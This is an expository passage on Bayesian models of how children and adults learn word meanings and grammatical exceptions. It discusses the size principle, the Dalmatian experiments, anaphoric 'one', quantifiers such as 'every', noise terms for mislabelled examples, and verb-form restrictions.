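| One-example trials first | 1.27, 1.20, 1.10 | 1.43, 1.24, 1.27 |
| Three-example trials first | 0.02, −0.02, −0.04 | −0.43, −0.30, −0.18 |

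The order of the trials made a large difference. The narrowing was strong when the single examples came first, even if the three examples appeared one at a time, but it disappeared when the three examples came first. Lewis and Frank pooled their results with the earlier ones and found that order changed the effect by 1.44 standard deviations, while timing changed it by 0.16, which was not statistically significant.

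They suggest that people carry information over between trials. Someone who has already seen three Dalmatians may treat the next one as a fourth example, and so give the "single" Dalmatian a narrow meaning too. The trial is then no longer a valid comparison between one example and three. Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments with children avoided this problem because each child saw only single examples or only sets of three.

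Two details fit this explanation less well. People behaved in the same way when the later trial used a different word, although a new word should have suggested a new category. Timing also mattered when the three examples came first. The effect turned negative only in that case, and this interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Lewis and Frank suggest that the extra difficulty of the task explains it, but they call this highly speculative.

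Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed the same data using only the trials each person saw first, which no earlier trial could have affected. Both the number of examples and their timing now had clear effects. In Caplan's statistical model, showing objects one at a time roughly tripled the odds of accepting basic-level matches, and showing one example instead of three multiplied those odds by about 140. In the later trials, people gave narrow meanings whatever they saw.

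This strengthens the case for narrowing, because the effect appears even when comparing people who had seen no other trials. But the size principle can't explain the effect of timing, because the likelihood of three Dalmatians is the same whether they appear together or one at a time. One explanation compatible with the principle is that people sometimes mistake similar objects seen a second apart for the same object, and so count fewer independent picks, but the reanalysis doesn't test this.

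Caplan prefers a model in which learners build one meaning as they go instead of comparing a list of hypotheses. When several objects are visible at once, the features they share reinforce one another, so even an inconspicuous feature can become part of the word's meaning. When objects appear in turn, the first one sets the meaning. Later objects that fit this meaning make the learner more confident of it but don't change it.

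The model closely matched the results of Spencer's group, missing the observed proportions by about 0.05 on average after Caplan tuned it on three of the seven conditions. But it has trouble with Lewis and Frank's data. If later examples that fit a word's meaning leave it unchanged, people who see Dalmatians one at a time shouldn't narrow the word. Lewis and Frank found that they did, and Caplan's own analysis of the first trials showed no sign that this narrowing depended on the timing.

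Another result from Spencer's group is harder to reconcile with the Bayesian account. Caplan reports that people who saw six similar objects one at a time narrowed the word's meaning no more than people who saw three. Under the size principle, the three extra examples should have had a large effect.

### Narrowing without a list of hypotheses

Xu and Tenenbaum argued that simple associative learning cannot explain the narrowing. An associative learner strengthens the link between a word and whatever is present when somebody says it. Every Dalmatian is a dog, so "fep" occurs with dogs as often as with Dalmatians. When Xu and Tenenbaum tried a simple associative network, it did not narrow the word's meaning.

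*A Computational Cognitive Model of Novel Word Generalization* (Nematzadeh, Grant and Stevenson, 2015) presents an associative model of novel word generalisation. The model describes each object by features at several levels, such as "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal", and features compete only with others at the same level, so "Dalmatian" competes with "poodle" for a share of the word's meaning, but not with "dog".

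At each level, the model counts how often the word has occurred with each feature and keeps an allowance, g, for features that haven't yet appeared. If the word has occurred with a Dalmatian c times, the weight of a new breed relative to a Dalmatian is g ÷ (c + g). In the version that represents a child, g starts at 0.5, so the relative weight of a new breed is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, after one Dalmatian and 0.5/3.5, or 0.14, after three.

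Variety has the opposite effect, because the model multiplies the allowance by the square of the number of different features seen at that level. After a Dalmatian, a poodle and a beagle, g is 4.5, and a new breed has 4.5/5.5, or 0.82, times the weight of any of these three.

The model reproduced the general pattern of the children's answers without any built-in preference for the basic level. To imitate adults, Nematzadeh and colleagues gave it larger allowances for narrower categories. They compared only the general patterns, because the model does not output a percentage of objects chosen.

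Nematzadeh and colleagues also looked at data that Joshua Abbott and colleagues had collected in 2012 on containers, clothing and seats. Adults extended a new word to the basic level readily for seats, moderately for clothing and not at all for containers. Xu and Tenenbaum's model captured these differences after one example. After three narrow examples, it predicted no such generalisation for any category, but people's generalisation still varied by category. The associative model reproduced the differences once Nematzadeh and colleagues assumed that people represent containers in more detail than seats. This assumption is plausible, but they made it after seeing the data.

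This rival model is more Bayesian than the label "associative" suggests. Apart from the squaring, its formula is the standard Bayesian estimate of unknown proportions. It also uses indirect negative evidence, because a new breed loses weight as more examples appear without it. But it has no nested hypotheses, so it narrows a word's meaning more slowly. Going from three Dalmatians to six only roughly halves a new breed's relative weight, from 0.14 to 0.08. Under the size principle, each additional example divides the odds of the broader meaning by the same factor. Experiments with many examples could therefore distinguish the two models. The finding that six examples narrow a word no more than three do is easier to reconcile with the slower model.

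The Bayesian model has also failed to predict some differences between children. It predicts that children who know more about a category will give a new word a narrower meaning after several similar examples. In two experiments published in 2015, children with more knowledge instead generalised more broadly than both less knowledgeable children and adults. This suggests a U-shaped path in which learners generalise narrowly at first, then more broadly, then narrowly again. Using children's own similarity judgments to build the model's categories did not remove the mismatch. The results count against the model as an account of how children develop, though adding children's knowledge of word structure might fix the model.

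### When more examples widen a category

In the results so far, people generalised less when they saw more examples within the same range. Research on sorting objects into two categories often finds the opposite, that people assign more borderline cases to a category when they have seen more of its members. *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* (Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues, 2019) tested both tasks with the same materials.

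The objects were rectangles with a vertical line inside, and in the simplest version only the position of the line mattered. Some people saw four examples of category A and others saw twelve, but the examples always ranged from 21 to 43 on a scale from 0 to 100. When A was the only category, the share of borderline objects that people accepted was 13.3 percentage points lower with twelve examples than with four. Ratings of how likely an object was to belong were 12.4 points lower.

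In another experiment, people also saw four examples of a category B, ranging from 73 to 87, and had to choose between the two labels. The eight additional examples of A now raised the share of borderline objects that people assigned to A by 7.4 points. When people instead rated how likely an object was to belong to A, the measured change was only 2.0 points, and the true change could easily have been zero.

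A line at position 58, halfway between the two sets of examples, illustrates how this could happen. With four examples of each category, the interval formula gives a probability of 0.21 that the line falls within A's range and 0.11 that it falls within B's. If the two categories are equally common, A is the better label, with a 65% share. Eight more examples of A have two effects:

- **They suggest that A is more common.** With twelve As and four Bs, a learner may conclude that A is three times as common. If nothing else changed, A's share would rise to 85%.
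- **They suggest that A's range is narrow.** The size principle reduces the probability that the line falls within A's range from 0.21 to 0.003. Even allowing for A being more common, its share would fall to 8%.

People's choices moved slightly towards A, so people seem to have given weight to how common the categories were and little or none to the size principle. Hendrickson and colleagues suspected that seeing two categories had changed people's assumptions about sampling. Examples from one category look as though somebody selected them from that category, whereas a mixture of two looks more like objects picked at random and labelled afterwards, which is weak sampling.

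A third experiment tested this by telling people where the examples came from. Some people read that the computer had chosen 16 objects at random and then classified them. They assigned more borderline objects to A than people who had seen only four As. Others read that a helpful teacher had picked eight additional As from a catalogue of that category, so the larger number was not evidence of how common A was. Their answers were almost identical to those of people who had seen only four. The teacher's involvement removed the widening but did not produce the narrowing that full strong sampling predicts.

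To avoid overgeneralising, a learner should therefore judge membership in each category separately and allow the answer "neither". With four examples of each category, A is the better label for a line at position 58, but the line has only a 0.21 probability of falling within A's range.

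## Handling examples that are ambiguous or mislabelled

The calculations so far have assumed that the learner knows what each example is and that it belongs to the category. A child listening to adults can't be sure of either. When someone points to a Dalmatian and says "fep", the example fits both "Dalmatians" and "dogs", but the child can see that it is a Dalmatian, and the size principle gives "Dalmatians" the higher likelihood because it is the smaller category. If the speaker points across a field at a Dalmatian standing beside a sheep, the child may not know which animal is the example. And if the speaker mistakes a spotted calf for a Dalmatian, the example doesn't belong to the category. Unclear examples and wrong ones each require a change to the likelihood.

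### Adding up the possible readings

When an example is unclear, the learner considers every case that could have produced it. Let x be what the learner perceives and r a possible reading of it, meaning a case that the speaker may have picked. The likelihood of a hypothesis is then a sum:

P(x | h) = sum of P(r | h) × P(x | r) over every reading r

The first factor is the probability that the speaker would pick that case if the hypothesis were true. The second is the probability that the case would look or sound the way it did.

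Suppose the screen in the number game blurs the last digit, whatever it is, so the player sees only a 6 followed by a smudge. Under "multiples of 10", the number must be 60, which has a probability of 1/10. Under "even numbers", it could be 60, 62, 64, 66 or 68, with a total probability of 5/50, which is also 1/10. The smudged number therefore favours neither rule, whereas a clear 60 would have multiplied the odds of "multiples of 10" over "even numbers" by 5.

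A partly legible example can still favour the smaller rule, but less strongly than a clear one. If the player is unsure only whether the last digit is 0 or 8, the likelihood is 1/10 under "multiples of 10" and 2/50 under "even numbers", a factor of 2.5 in favour of the smaller rule. Ambiguity can also favour the larger rule. If the player learns only that the number is between 62 and 78 inclusive, the likelihood is 1/10 under "multiples of 10", because only 70 qualifies, and 9/50 under "even numbers".

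The learner must sum over the possible readings of an ambiguous example rather than pick a favourite. A player who already suspects "multiples of 10" may read every smudged number in the sixties as 60. Four such numbers would multiply the odds in favour of that hypothesis by 625, when they should have left the odds unchanged.

### What "one" stands for

The English word "one" has become a standard test case for learning from ambiguous examples. In "Look, a red bottle! Do you see another one?", the antecedent of "one" (the words it stands for) could be "red bottle" or just "bottle". Adults usually choose "red bottle", but in "I like the yellow bottle, but you like that one", "one" can easily mean a bottle of another colour.

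The child also has to learn what kind of phrase "one" can replace. Linguists distinguish a bare noun (N⁰) from a noun group (N′), which is a noun with any modifiers but without "a" or "the". "Red bottle" is a noun group, while "bottle" can be either, since a noun group may have no modifiers.

In the standard analysis, "one" replaces noun groups and never bare nouns. English speakers accept "I met the student from Peoria and you met the one from Podunk" but reject "I met the member of Congress and you met the one of the Ballroom Dance Team". "Of Congress" completes the meaning of "member" rather than adding a detail, so "member" by itself is only a bare noun, and "one" cannot replace it.

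The child therefore faces two pairs of nested hypotheses:

| Question | Smaller hypothesis | Larger hypothesis | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which phrases can "one" replace? | Bare nouns, such as "bottle" | Noun groups, such as "bottle" and "red bottle" | The larger |
| What can "one" refer to after "a red bottle"? | Red bottles | Bottles of any colour | Usually the smaller |

Hypotheses about syntax and hypotheses about meaning nest in opposite directions, because adding a word to a phrase usually narrows what it describes. Preferring the smaller hypothesis therefore helps a learner infer the meaning but misleads it about the syntax.

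Lidz, Waxman and Freedman (2003) tested whether 18-month-olds understand "one" as adults do. The infants saw a red bottle and heard "Look, a red bottle!" They then saw a red bottle beside a purple one. Infants preferred the purple bottle when they heard a neutral question, "What do you see now?", or "Do you see another bottle?" They preferred the red bottle when they heard "Do you see another one?" or were asked about "another red bottle". Pearl and Mis (*The role of indirect positive evidence in syntactic acquisition*, 2016) estimated from the published graphs that infants looked at the red bottle 58.7% of the time when they heard "one" or "red bottle", and 45.9% of the time in the other two conditions.

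Infants seem to hear little that shows whether "one" stands for a bare noun or a noun group. Lidz and colleagues found 792 uses of "one" with an antecedent in transcripts of adults talking to children, and only two settled the question. *The Case of Anaphoric One* quotes such an exchange, in which a child asks for another flat tire and the mother answers, "No. I don't think I have one." She does have a tire, so "one" must mean "flat tire", which can only be a noun group. Lidz and colleagues concluded that children never consider the bare-noun hypothesis.

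### Learning from the balls that are never mentioned

In *Learning the unlearnable*, Regier and Gahl (2004) replied that ambiguous sentences can teach the right reading. Their learner hears sentences such as "I'll play with this red ball and you can play with that one", and each time "one" refers to a red ball. Each sentence fits both possible antecedents, "ball" and "red ball". But if "one" meant only "ball", it should sometimes refer to a ball of another colour, and it never does.

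The model has four hypotheses, each with a prior of 1/4. In one of them, "one" stands for "red ball". In the other three, it stands for "ball" under different grammatical analyses. Regier and Gahl assumed a world with balls of only two colours, so each red ball has a likelihood of 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/2 under the others. After n examples, the posterior of "red ball" is:

1 ÷ (1 + 3/2^n)

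The probability of the narrower hypothesis rises from 0.25 to 0.40 after one example, 0.73 after three and 0.91 after five. With more colours, the learner would need fewer examples. Regier and Gahl found 31 sentences of the right form in 164 hours of recorded conversation, or one every 5.3 hours. At that rate, a child could hear five of them within a few days.

The result refutes the argument that evidence consistent with several hypotheses can't help a learner choose between them. It is weaker evidence about how children learn "one", because Regier and Gahl used only sentences in which the earlier phrase contains an adjective. They also assumed that "one" always includes the adjective, though they acknowledged that it doesn't.

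### Using every sentence with "one"

Most sentences with "one" contain no such adjective. *When Domain-General Learning Fails and When It Succeeds* (Pearl and Lidz, 2009) describes a learner that used these sentences too. Infants can recognise nouns as a category at 14 months, and Pearl and Lidz estimated that a child hears about 4,000 uses of "one" between then and 18 months.

Their learner estimates two probabilities, both starting at 0.5. One is the probability that "one" replaces a noun group and not a bare noun (call it G). The other is the probability that, when "one" replaces a noun group and an adjective is available, it includes the adjective (call it A). After "Jack wants a red ball. Lily has one", when Lily's ball is red, the learner adds up three readings:

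- "One" replaces the bare noun "ball", and the ball happens to be red. The probability is (1 − G) × 1/c, where c is the number of properties that the speaker might have mentioned.
- "One" replaces the noun group "ball", and the ball happens to be red. The probability is G × (1 − A) × 1/c.
- "One" replaces "red ball", so the ball has to be red. The probability is G × A.

Pearl and Lidz set c to 49, since children of this age know about 49 adjectives. At the start, the three probabilities are 0.010, 0.005 and 0.250. The two noun-group readings make up 96% of the total, so the sentence counts as 0.96 of an example for noun groups.

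"Jack wants a ball. Lily has one" has only two readings, because "one" can replace either a bare noun or a noun group. If "one" replaces bare nouns, the antecedent must be a noun alone. If it replaces noun groups, the model gives a noun alone a probability of 0.744, because 346 of the 465 noun phrases that Pearl and Lidz counted in speech to a young child had no modifier. If each reading starts with a probability of 0.5, the noun-group reading ends up with 0.372 ÷ (0.372 + 0.5), or 43%.

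| Sentence and situation | Expected number | Credit to noun groups at the start |
|---|---|---|
| "Jack wants a red ball. Lily doesn't have one", when Lily has a ball of another colour | 10 | 1 |
| "Jack wants a red ball. Lily has one", when Lily's ball is red | 183 | 0.96 |
| "Jack wants a ball. Lily has one" | 3,805 | 0.43 |
| Ungrammatical uses | 19 | Ignored |

After each example, the learner's new estimate of G is (0.5 + total credit) ÷ (1 + number of examples). A credit of 0.43 is only slightly below one half, but it lowers the estimate, and the next such sentence then earns even less credit. By the time G is 0.26, the credit is only 0.21. Sentences without an adjective outnumber the helpful ones by about 20 to 1, and they gradually push the learner towards bare nouns. The table gives the results, averaged over 1,000 simulated learners:

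| Sentences the learner uses | "One" replaces a noun group (G) | It includes the adjective (A) | Adult reading (G × A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grammatical sentences | 0.261 | 0.997 | 0.260 |
| Only those with an adjective | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Only the unambiguous ones | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.903 |

The learner with the most data ends with a probability for the adult reading close to its initial 0.25. Its estimate for the meaning is almost perfect but rarely applies, because the learner assigns a high probability to "one" replacing a bare noun. These settings also favoured the learner. If it calculates the share of nouns without modifiers from the types of phrase that the grammar allows, that share falls from 0.744 to 0.25, and the probability of the adult reading falls to 0.049. The learner succeeded more often than not only when the share was above about 0.85, which is unrealistically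 high.

Pearl and Lidz conclude that children must ignore sentences without an adjective, and that any probabilistic learner that uses all the data will have the same problem. Their conclusion depends on what the speaker is choosing. The 0.744 figure is calculated as if "ball" were picked at random from all noun groups. But by the time the child hears "one", the speaker has already said "Jack wants a ball", and "ball" is the only antecedent available under either hypothesis. Given the earlier sentence, both likelihoods are 1, so the example should leave the odds unchanged. In that case, the failure comes from applying the size principle to a choice that the speaker did not make when using "one", and a learner with the right likelihood does not need to filter out these sentences.

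Pearl and Lidz explain the filter in a similar way, suggesting that children learn only when they are uncertain how to interpret a sentence. Here "one" means a ball whether "ball" is a bare noun or a noun group, so the child has no uncertainty to resolve.

### Help from other pronouns

Pearl and Mis tried adding data instead of removing them. In "Look at the cute penguin. I want to hug it", "it" replaces "the cute penguin", so its antecedent must include "cute". A child who notices that the antecedents of such pronouns always include the adjective might expect the same of "one".

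In transcripts of speech to a girl called Eve, Pearl and Mis found no unambiguous examples of "one". Scaling up from the transcripts, they estimated that between 14 and 18 months of age, a child hears 242 ambiguous examples with an adjective, 2,743 without, and 3,073 examples of other pronouns whose antecedent includes a modifier. They assumed that the child considers 10 properties at a time instead of 49, and kept the same estimate of how often noun groups lack a modifier. The table shows averages over 1,000 simulations. The last column is the probability that a learner who looks at the familiar bottle does so because they read "one" as "red bottle".

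| Learner | "One" replaces a noun group | Antecedent includes the adjective | Looks at the familiar bottle | Adult reading when it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows in advance that "one" replaces noun groups, and uses only unambiguous examples | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.306 |
| Ignores sentences without an adjective | 0.991 | 0.963 | 0.574 | 0.918 |
| Uses all sentences with "one" | 0.246 | 0.379 | 0.464 | 0.050 |
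| Also uses other pronouns | 0.368 | 1.000 | 0.587 | 0.998 |

The learner with built-in grammatical knowledge does poorly because it has no unambiguous examples, and the rule that "one" replaces noun groups does not determine whether the antecedent is "bottle" or "red bottle". The learner that uses other pronouns matches the infants' 58.7% exactly, although it still favours bare nouns. Given "a red bottle" followed by "another one", it assigns such a high probability to an antecedent that includes "red" that only the noun group "red bottle" fits.

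Infants could therefore pass the test without knowing the adult grammar. A child who learned this way would understand "one" correctly in nearly every conversation but would accept sentences in which "the one of the bowl" means "the edge of the bowl". Researchers have not established when children start to reject such sentences.

The exact match shows only that the learner chose the adult reading almost every time, because Pearl and Mis built the two looking rates from the experiment, 45.9% and 58.7%, into the model as its lowest and highest possible values. More persuasively, the learner behaved the same way when Pearl and Mis varied the number of properties that the child considers from 2 to 49. The learner that ignores sentences without an adjective failed with 5 or fewer properties, and the learner that uses all sentences with "one" could succeed with 20 or more.

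A child would still need a way to reach the adult grammar. *Indirect Evidence and the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Foraker, Regier and colleagues, 2009) showed that a Bayesian learner can do so from realistic speech. Nouns such as "edge" often come with a completing phrase such as "of the cup", but "one" never does, and the learner takes that absence as evidence. As Pearl and Mis point out, the learner needs fairly sophisticated knowledge of which phrases complete a noun's meaning, so children may not learn this way until after 18 months.

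The debate also assumes that "one" must share a grammatical category with its antecedent. Payne and colleagues argued in 2013 that the two need only share a type of meaning, because adults accept antecedents that do not form a grammatical unit. If they are right, children do not ultimately have to learn whether "one" stands for a bare noun or a noun group.

### "Every" and "some"

Words such as "every" and "some" also raise the subset problem. If there are any girls and every girl ran, then some girl ran, so the situations that make "every girl ran" true are a subset of those that make "some girl ran" true. A child who thinks "every" means "some" will therefore find that simple statements such as "Every girl ran" are true whenever adults truthfully say them.

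In separate work on quantifiers from 2012, Piantadosi and colleagues used the size principle to solve this problem. Suppose there are five girls, and when at least one of them ran, the number who ran is equally likely to be anything from one to five. All five ran in a fifth of these situations, so each time a child hears "every girl ran" when all five did, the odds that "every" means "all" rather than "at least one" are multiplied by 5.

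Rasin and Aravind (2020), in *The nature of the semantic stimulus*, asked whether children need the size principle to learn what "every" means. They examined recordings of 12 British children from about age two to three. The children's mothers used "every", including in words such as "everybody", in 746 of 339,713 utterances. Few of these would have been false if "every" meant "some". Parents object when children say false things, which could provide negative examples, but the children used "every" in only 72 utterances.

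However, many of the mothers' utterances would have been odd if "every" meant "some". For example, a speaker who can see that somebody has arrived can sensibly ask "Is everybody here?" but not "Is anybody here?" Rasin and Aravind found that children regularly hear uses of "every" like this. A child who can recognise the oddness has grounds to reject the broader meaning without using the size principle.

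This requires a two-year-old to keep track of what the speaker already knows, and the corpus can't establish whether two-year-olds can do that. If they can, the evidence also fits easily into a Bayesian model. If "everybody" meant "somebody", a speaker would almost never ask the question in a room with people in it, so the broader meaning gives the example a likelihood close to zero. Pragmatics and the size principle then both contribute to the same likelihood.

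Rasin and Aravind also found little in mothers' speech to stop children from choosing too narrow a meaning for "every". For instance, the speech contained no systematic evidence against a meaning that applies only to groups of more than two. The size principle makes the problem worse. Suppose a child expects 1% of uses to involve groups of one or two if the ordinary meaning is correct. If none of the 746 recorded uses did, the odds of the over-narrow meaning would rise by a factor of (1 ÷ 0.99)^746, or about 1,800. The recordings cover only 1–2% of what the children heard during that period, so the full factor could be far larger.

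Rasin and Aravind suggest that either the child never considers such meanings or a bias, such as a preference for simpler ones, keeps the child from adopting them. If the child never heard "every" used for pairs, that absence would eventually outweigh a preference of any fixed strength. A likelihood that accounts for the word "both" would help more. English speakers usually say "both" for two things, so a child who knows this word should not expect to hear "every" for pairs, and its absence there is much weaker evidence.

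### One mistake can eliminate the right hypothesis

Under the basic size principle, any hypothesis that excludes an observed example has a likelihood of zero, so one mislabelled example can permanently eliminate the correct hypothesis. Pearl and Lidz point out that Regier and Gahl's learner has this weakness. If someone mentions a red ball and "one" then refers to a purple ball, even once, the probability that "one" means "red ball" falls to zero, however often "one" referred to a red ball before. Such an example need not be an error, since adults sometimes use "one" this way.

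The remedy is a noise term, which allows for a small probability that an example is a mistake. Let ε be this probability, and suppose that a mistake is equally likely to land on any of the N possible cases. For a hypothesis with k members:

P(x | h) = (1 − ε)/k + ε/N if h includes x, and ε/N otherwise

This resembles the formula for examples that are only sometimes strongly sampled, except that a case outside the hypothesis has a small probability instead of zero, because nobody has checked that it belongs.

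In the earlier example, "multiples of 10" contains 10 of the 100 numbers and "even numbers" contains 50. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the program prints nine multiples of 10 and one 34.

| Example | Likelihood under "multiples of 10" | Likelihood under "even numbers" | Effect on the odds of the smaller rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A multiple of 10 | 0.95/10 + 0.0005 = 0.0955 | 0.95/50 + 0.0005 = 0.0195 | Multiplies by 4.9 |
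| 34 | 0.0005 | 0.0195 | Divides by 39 |

The nine multiples of 10 multiply the odds in favour of the smaller rule by about 1.6 million, and the 34 divides them by 39, so with equal priors the smaller rule is still favoured by about 40,000 to 1. Without the noise term, the 34 would reduce the smaller rule's probability to zero. If the stray number had been odd, such as 37, it would have counted as a mistake under both rules and left the odds unchanged.

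The exact size of the noise term matters much less than having one:

| Probability of a mistake (ε) | Each multiple of 10 multiplies the odds by | One 34 divides them by | Final odds for the smaller rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | Eliminates the smaller rule | 0 |
| 0.001 | 5.0 | 1,999 | 970 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 4.9 | 39 | 42,000 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 9 | 94,000 to 1 |

Pearl and Lidz protected their own learner in another way, by having it estimate how often "one" replaces a noun group instead of choosing between "always" and "never". A single odd sentence therefore changes the estimate only slightly. But the ten unambiguous sentences also can't rule out bare nouns, which they would do if the learner had to choose one rule and treated every example as correct.

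### Real exceptions that look like mistakes

A learner who allows for mistakes will sometimes dismiss a correct example. Suppose the rule is "even numbers", but the program prints a multiple of 10 95% of the time and one of the other 40 even numbers, each equally likely, 5% of the time. Suppose also that the learner knows these probabilities and is comparing this rule with "multiples of 10".

If the learner trusts every example, the first number such as 34 is enough to decide between the rules, and it should appear after about 20 examples on average. With a 5% noise term, a 34 multiplies the odds of "even numbers" by only 3.4, because it could easily be a mistake, and each multiple of 10 then lowers those odds slightly. If 5% of the numbers really are mistakes, the learner needs about 84 examples on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the true rule.

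Discarding rare examples as noise loses the most information when the informative examples are rarer than the errors. In the transcripts that Lidz and colleagues searched, two uses of "one" could settle its meaning and four were ungrammatical. *The Case of Anaphoric One* describes the useful examples as below noise level. Rasin and Aravind assume for simplicity that a child can disregard up to 2% of the input. A child who did so here would discard both unambiguous examples along with the errors.

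Repetition can help distinguish exceptions from mistakes. Suppose the learner compares plain "multiples of 10" with "multiples of 10, and also 7", and the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against the exception. With ε at 0.05, one 7 multiplies the odds of the exception by about 174, so the plain rule is still more probable and the learner treats the 7 as a mistake. A second 7 soon afterwards brings the total factor to about 30,000 and makes the exception more probable, because random errors would rarely produce the same number twice.

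This works only if errors are scattered. A speaker who wrongly believes that a neighbour's spotted terrier is a Dalmatian will call it a fep every day, so the learner will hear it labelled repeatedly, as a real fep would be. Those repetitions reflect a single mistake and should count as one example. The same label from a second speaker who did not learn it from the first is much better evidence that the terrier is a fep.

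## Learning the exceptions to a grammatical pattern

English speakers can say "gave her the hat" (the double-object form) or "gave the hat to her", but "donate", Hsu and Chater's example, allows only the second. Many verbs allow both, and speakers readily extend the double-object form to new verbs. Yang (2018) notes in *Three Equations* that people could say "I texted them the score" as soon as "text" became a verb. A child who has learned this pattern has good reason to apply it to "donate", and nobody tells the child that "donate" is an exception.

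Linguists call this Baker's paradox, after C. L. Baker, who described it in 1979. Under the subset principle, a child would use a verb in a form only after hearing it there, but children do extend verbs to new forms, sometimes wrongly, as in "I said her no". A verb's meaning only partly predicts which forms it allows. The double-object form usually describes giving somebody something. However, *Variability, negative evidence, and the acquisition of verb argument constructions* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott, 2010) points out that "kick" allows this form and "carry" does not, although kicking a thing is no more likely than carrying it to put it in somebody's possession.

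Never having heard a form isn't enough to explain why people reject it either. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, compare two passive sentences, "The editor was defenestrated by the writer" and "One hour was lasted by the meeting". Most people have probably heard neither verb in the passive, yet they accept the first sentence and reject the second.

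The excluded-share formula gives the weight of each example once the learner knows how often the missing form should have appeared. A child who has just met a verb has to base that expectation on other verbs.

### Learning how much verbs vary

Perfors and colleagues explain their model with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Somebody draws marbles from several bags and finds that each bag holds either only black marbles or only white ones. One black marble from a new bag is then enough to predict that the rest of that bag is black. If the earlier bags had all held a mixture, one marble would be weak evidence about the rest. In the model, each verb is a bag, each use of the verb is a marble, and the marble's colour is the grammatical form used.

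The learner counts how often each verb appears in each form, and uses the counts from all the verbs to estimate two numbers. The first, β, is a form's overall share of uses. The second, α, measures how closely individual verbs follow that overall share. If α is large, all verbs behave alike. If it is small, each verb keeps mostly to one form. In a model of this type, the probability that a verb's next use takes a particular form is:

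(uses of the verb in that form + α × β) ÷ (all uses of the verb + α)

Suppose 60% of all uses take the double-object form, and the learner has heard one verb only in the "to" form. The table gives the probability that that verb's next use takes the double-object form.

| Times heard, always in the "to" form | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
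| 100 | 0.0006 | 0.006 | 0.05 |

A learner who has found that verbs each keep to one form needs only one example of a new verb to expect the same of it, compared with about a hundred for a learner who has found that verbs mix their forms.

The learner infers α using Bayes' rule. Suppose that both forms are equally common overall and that the learner hears a verb twice. The probability that both uses take the same form is 0.955 if α is 0.1 and 0.545 if α is 10, a ratio of 1.75. If the learner hears ten verbs twice each, and each verb takes the same form both times, the odds of the smaller α over the larger rise by a factor of 1.75^10, or about 270. This is the same reasoning as the size principle, applied to how verbs behave in general.

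### Adults learning invented verbs

Elizabeth Wonnacott, Elissa Newport and Michael Tanenhaus had already shown in 2008 that adults learn this kind of expectation. Over five days, they taught people an invented language with eight verbs and two word orders that had the same meaning. One order was seven times as common as the other. For some learners, every verb used both orders in that proportion. For the others, seven verbs used only the common order and one used only the rare order.

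Everyone then heard new verbs, some only in the rare order. People whose earlier verbs had appeared in both orders used these new verbs in the common order at nearly its overall rate of 87.5%. People whose earlier verbs had each appeared in only one order mostly used the new verbs in the order they had heard.

Perfors and colleagues tested two versions of their model on this language. The version with a fixed prior for α and β put the new verb in the common order only 60% of the time, because its prior slightly favoured verbs that keep to one form. The version that also learned this prior from the data came close to 87.5%. The comparison with people is not exact, because they heard each new verb four times. The model was given only one example because it doesn't forget.

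### Verbs in speech to one child

A single α can't describe English, where some verbs mix the two forms and others don't. Perfors and colleagues therefore let the model sort verbs into classes, each with its own α and β. The model inferred the number of classes and which verbs belonged to each, with a prior that favoured fewer classes.

The model's input was the counts of both forms for each relevant verb in adults' speech to Adam, the boy whose transcripts were also used in the comparison of four kinds of grammar. "Give" appeared 106 times in the double-object form and 44 times in the "to" form. "Make" appeared 11 times, always in the double-object form, and "say" 6 times, always in the "to" form. The model tended to put verbs that appeared in both forms in one class and verbs that appeared in only one form in others. Its confidence was high for frequent verbs such as "give" and "make" and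 much lower for rare ones such as "pay".

Learners restrict frequent verbs sooner because each use adds evidence. Suppose every verb in the mixed class takes the "to" form as often as "give" does, 44 times out of 150. Each "to" use of a verb then multiplies the odds that the verb allows only that form by 150/44, or about 3.4. The learner is still unsure after one use, but six such uses multiply the odds by about 1,600.

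The factor is far smaller if mixed verbs differ in how often they take "to". If their shares of "to" uses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a mixed verb has a 1/7 chance of producing six "to" uses in a row, so the six uses multiply the odds by only 7. The learner therefore needs to know the average share and how much the share varies between verbs.

The model used rare verbs in the wrong form more often than frequent ones. It also made fewer such errors as it received more of the transcripts, even with verbs that had appeared equally often. With verbs that had appeared only once, it overgeneralised less than a third as much at the last of five stages as at the second, because it now assigned a higher probability to the existence of restricted classes. Without classes, the model overgeneralised more but showed the same general pattern. Children and adults also find these errors more acceptable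 with rare verbs.

Adding information about meaning reduced the errors further. Three features of meaning helped the model even when each matched the verb's class only 60% of the time. But the model failed with thirteen features when six suggested that all the verbs belonged together and the other seven varied at random.

Perfors and colleagues acknowledge that the model received only the two relevant forms, so it didn't have to learn which absences matter. The model also predicts how often people will use a form, not whether it is grammatical, so a low predicted frequency could mean that the form is wrong or just uncommon.

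### The objection that most words are rare

The linguist Charles Yang argues that children can't rely on absence because most words are too rare. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. In a vocabulary of N words, the word at rank r has the probability:

1 ÷ (r × H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N

In a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the most common word makes up about 13% of everything people say, while the 500 rarest words together make up only 9%. Specific combinations of words are even rarer.

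Yang illustrates this with "a" and "the". Any singular countable noun can follow either word, but "the bathroom" is much more common than "a bathroom", and the reverse is true of "bath". In the Brown Corpus, a collection of printed English, 25.2% of 4,664 nouns appeared with both words. Yang calculated that 26.5% would do so if nouns combined freely with either word, so the gaps are about what chance would produce. A learner who assumed that every missing combination was ungrammatical would wrongly rule out one of the two words for about three quarters of the nouns.

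The same problem affects real exceptions. English speakers say "the child is asleep" but not "the asleep child", and "afraid", "alone" and "awake" work the same way. In *Negative Knowledge from Positive Evidence* (Yang, 2015), counts from speech to children indicate that never appearing before a noun doesn't set these adjectives apart, because many ordinary adjectives never do so either.

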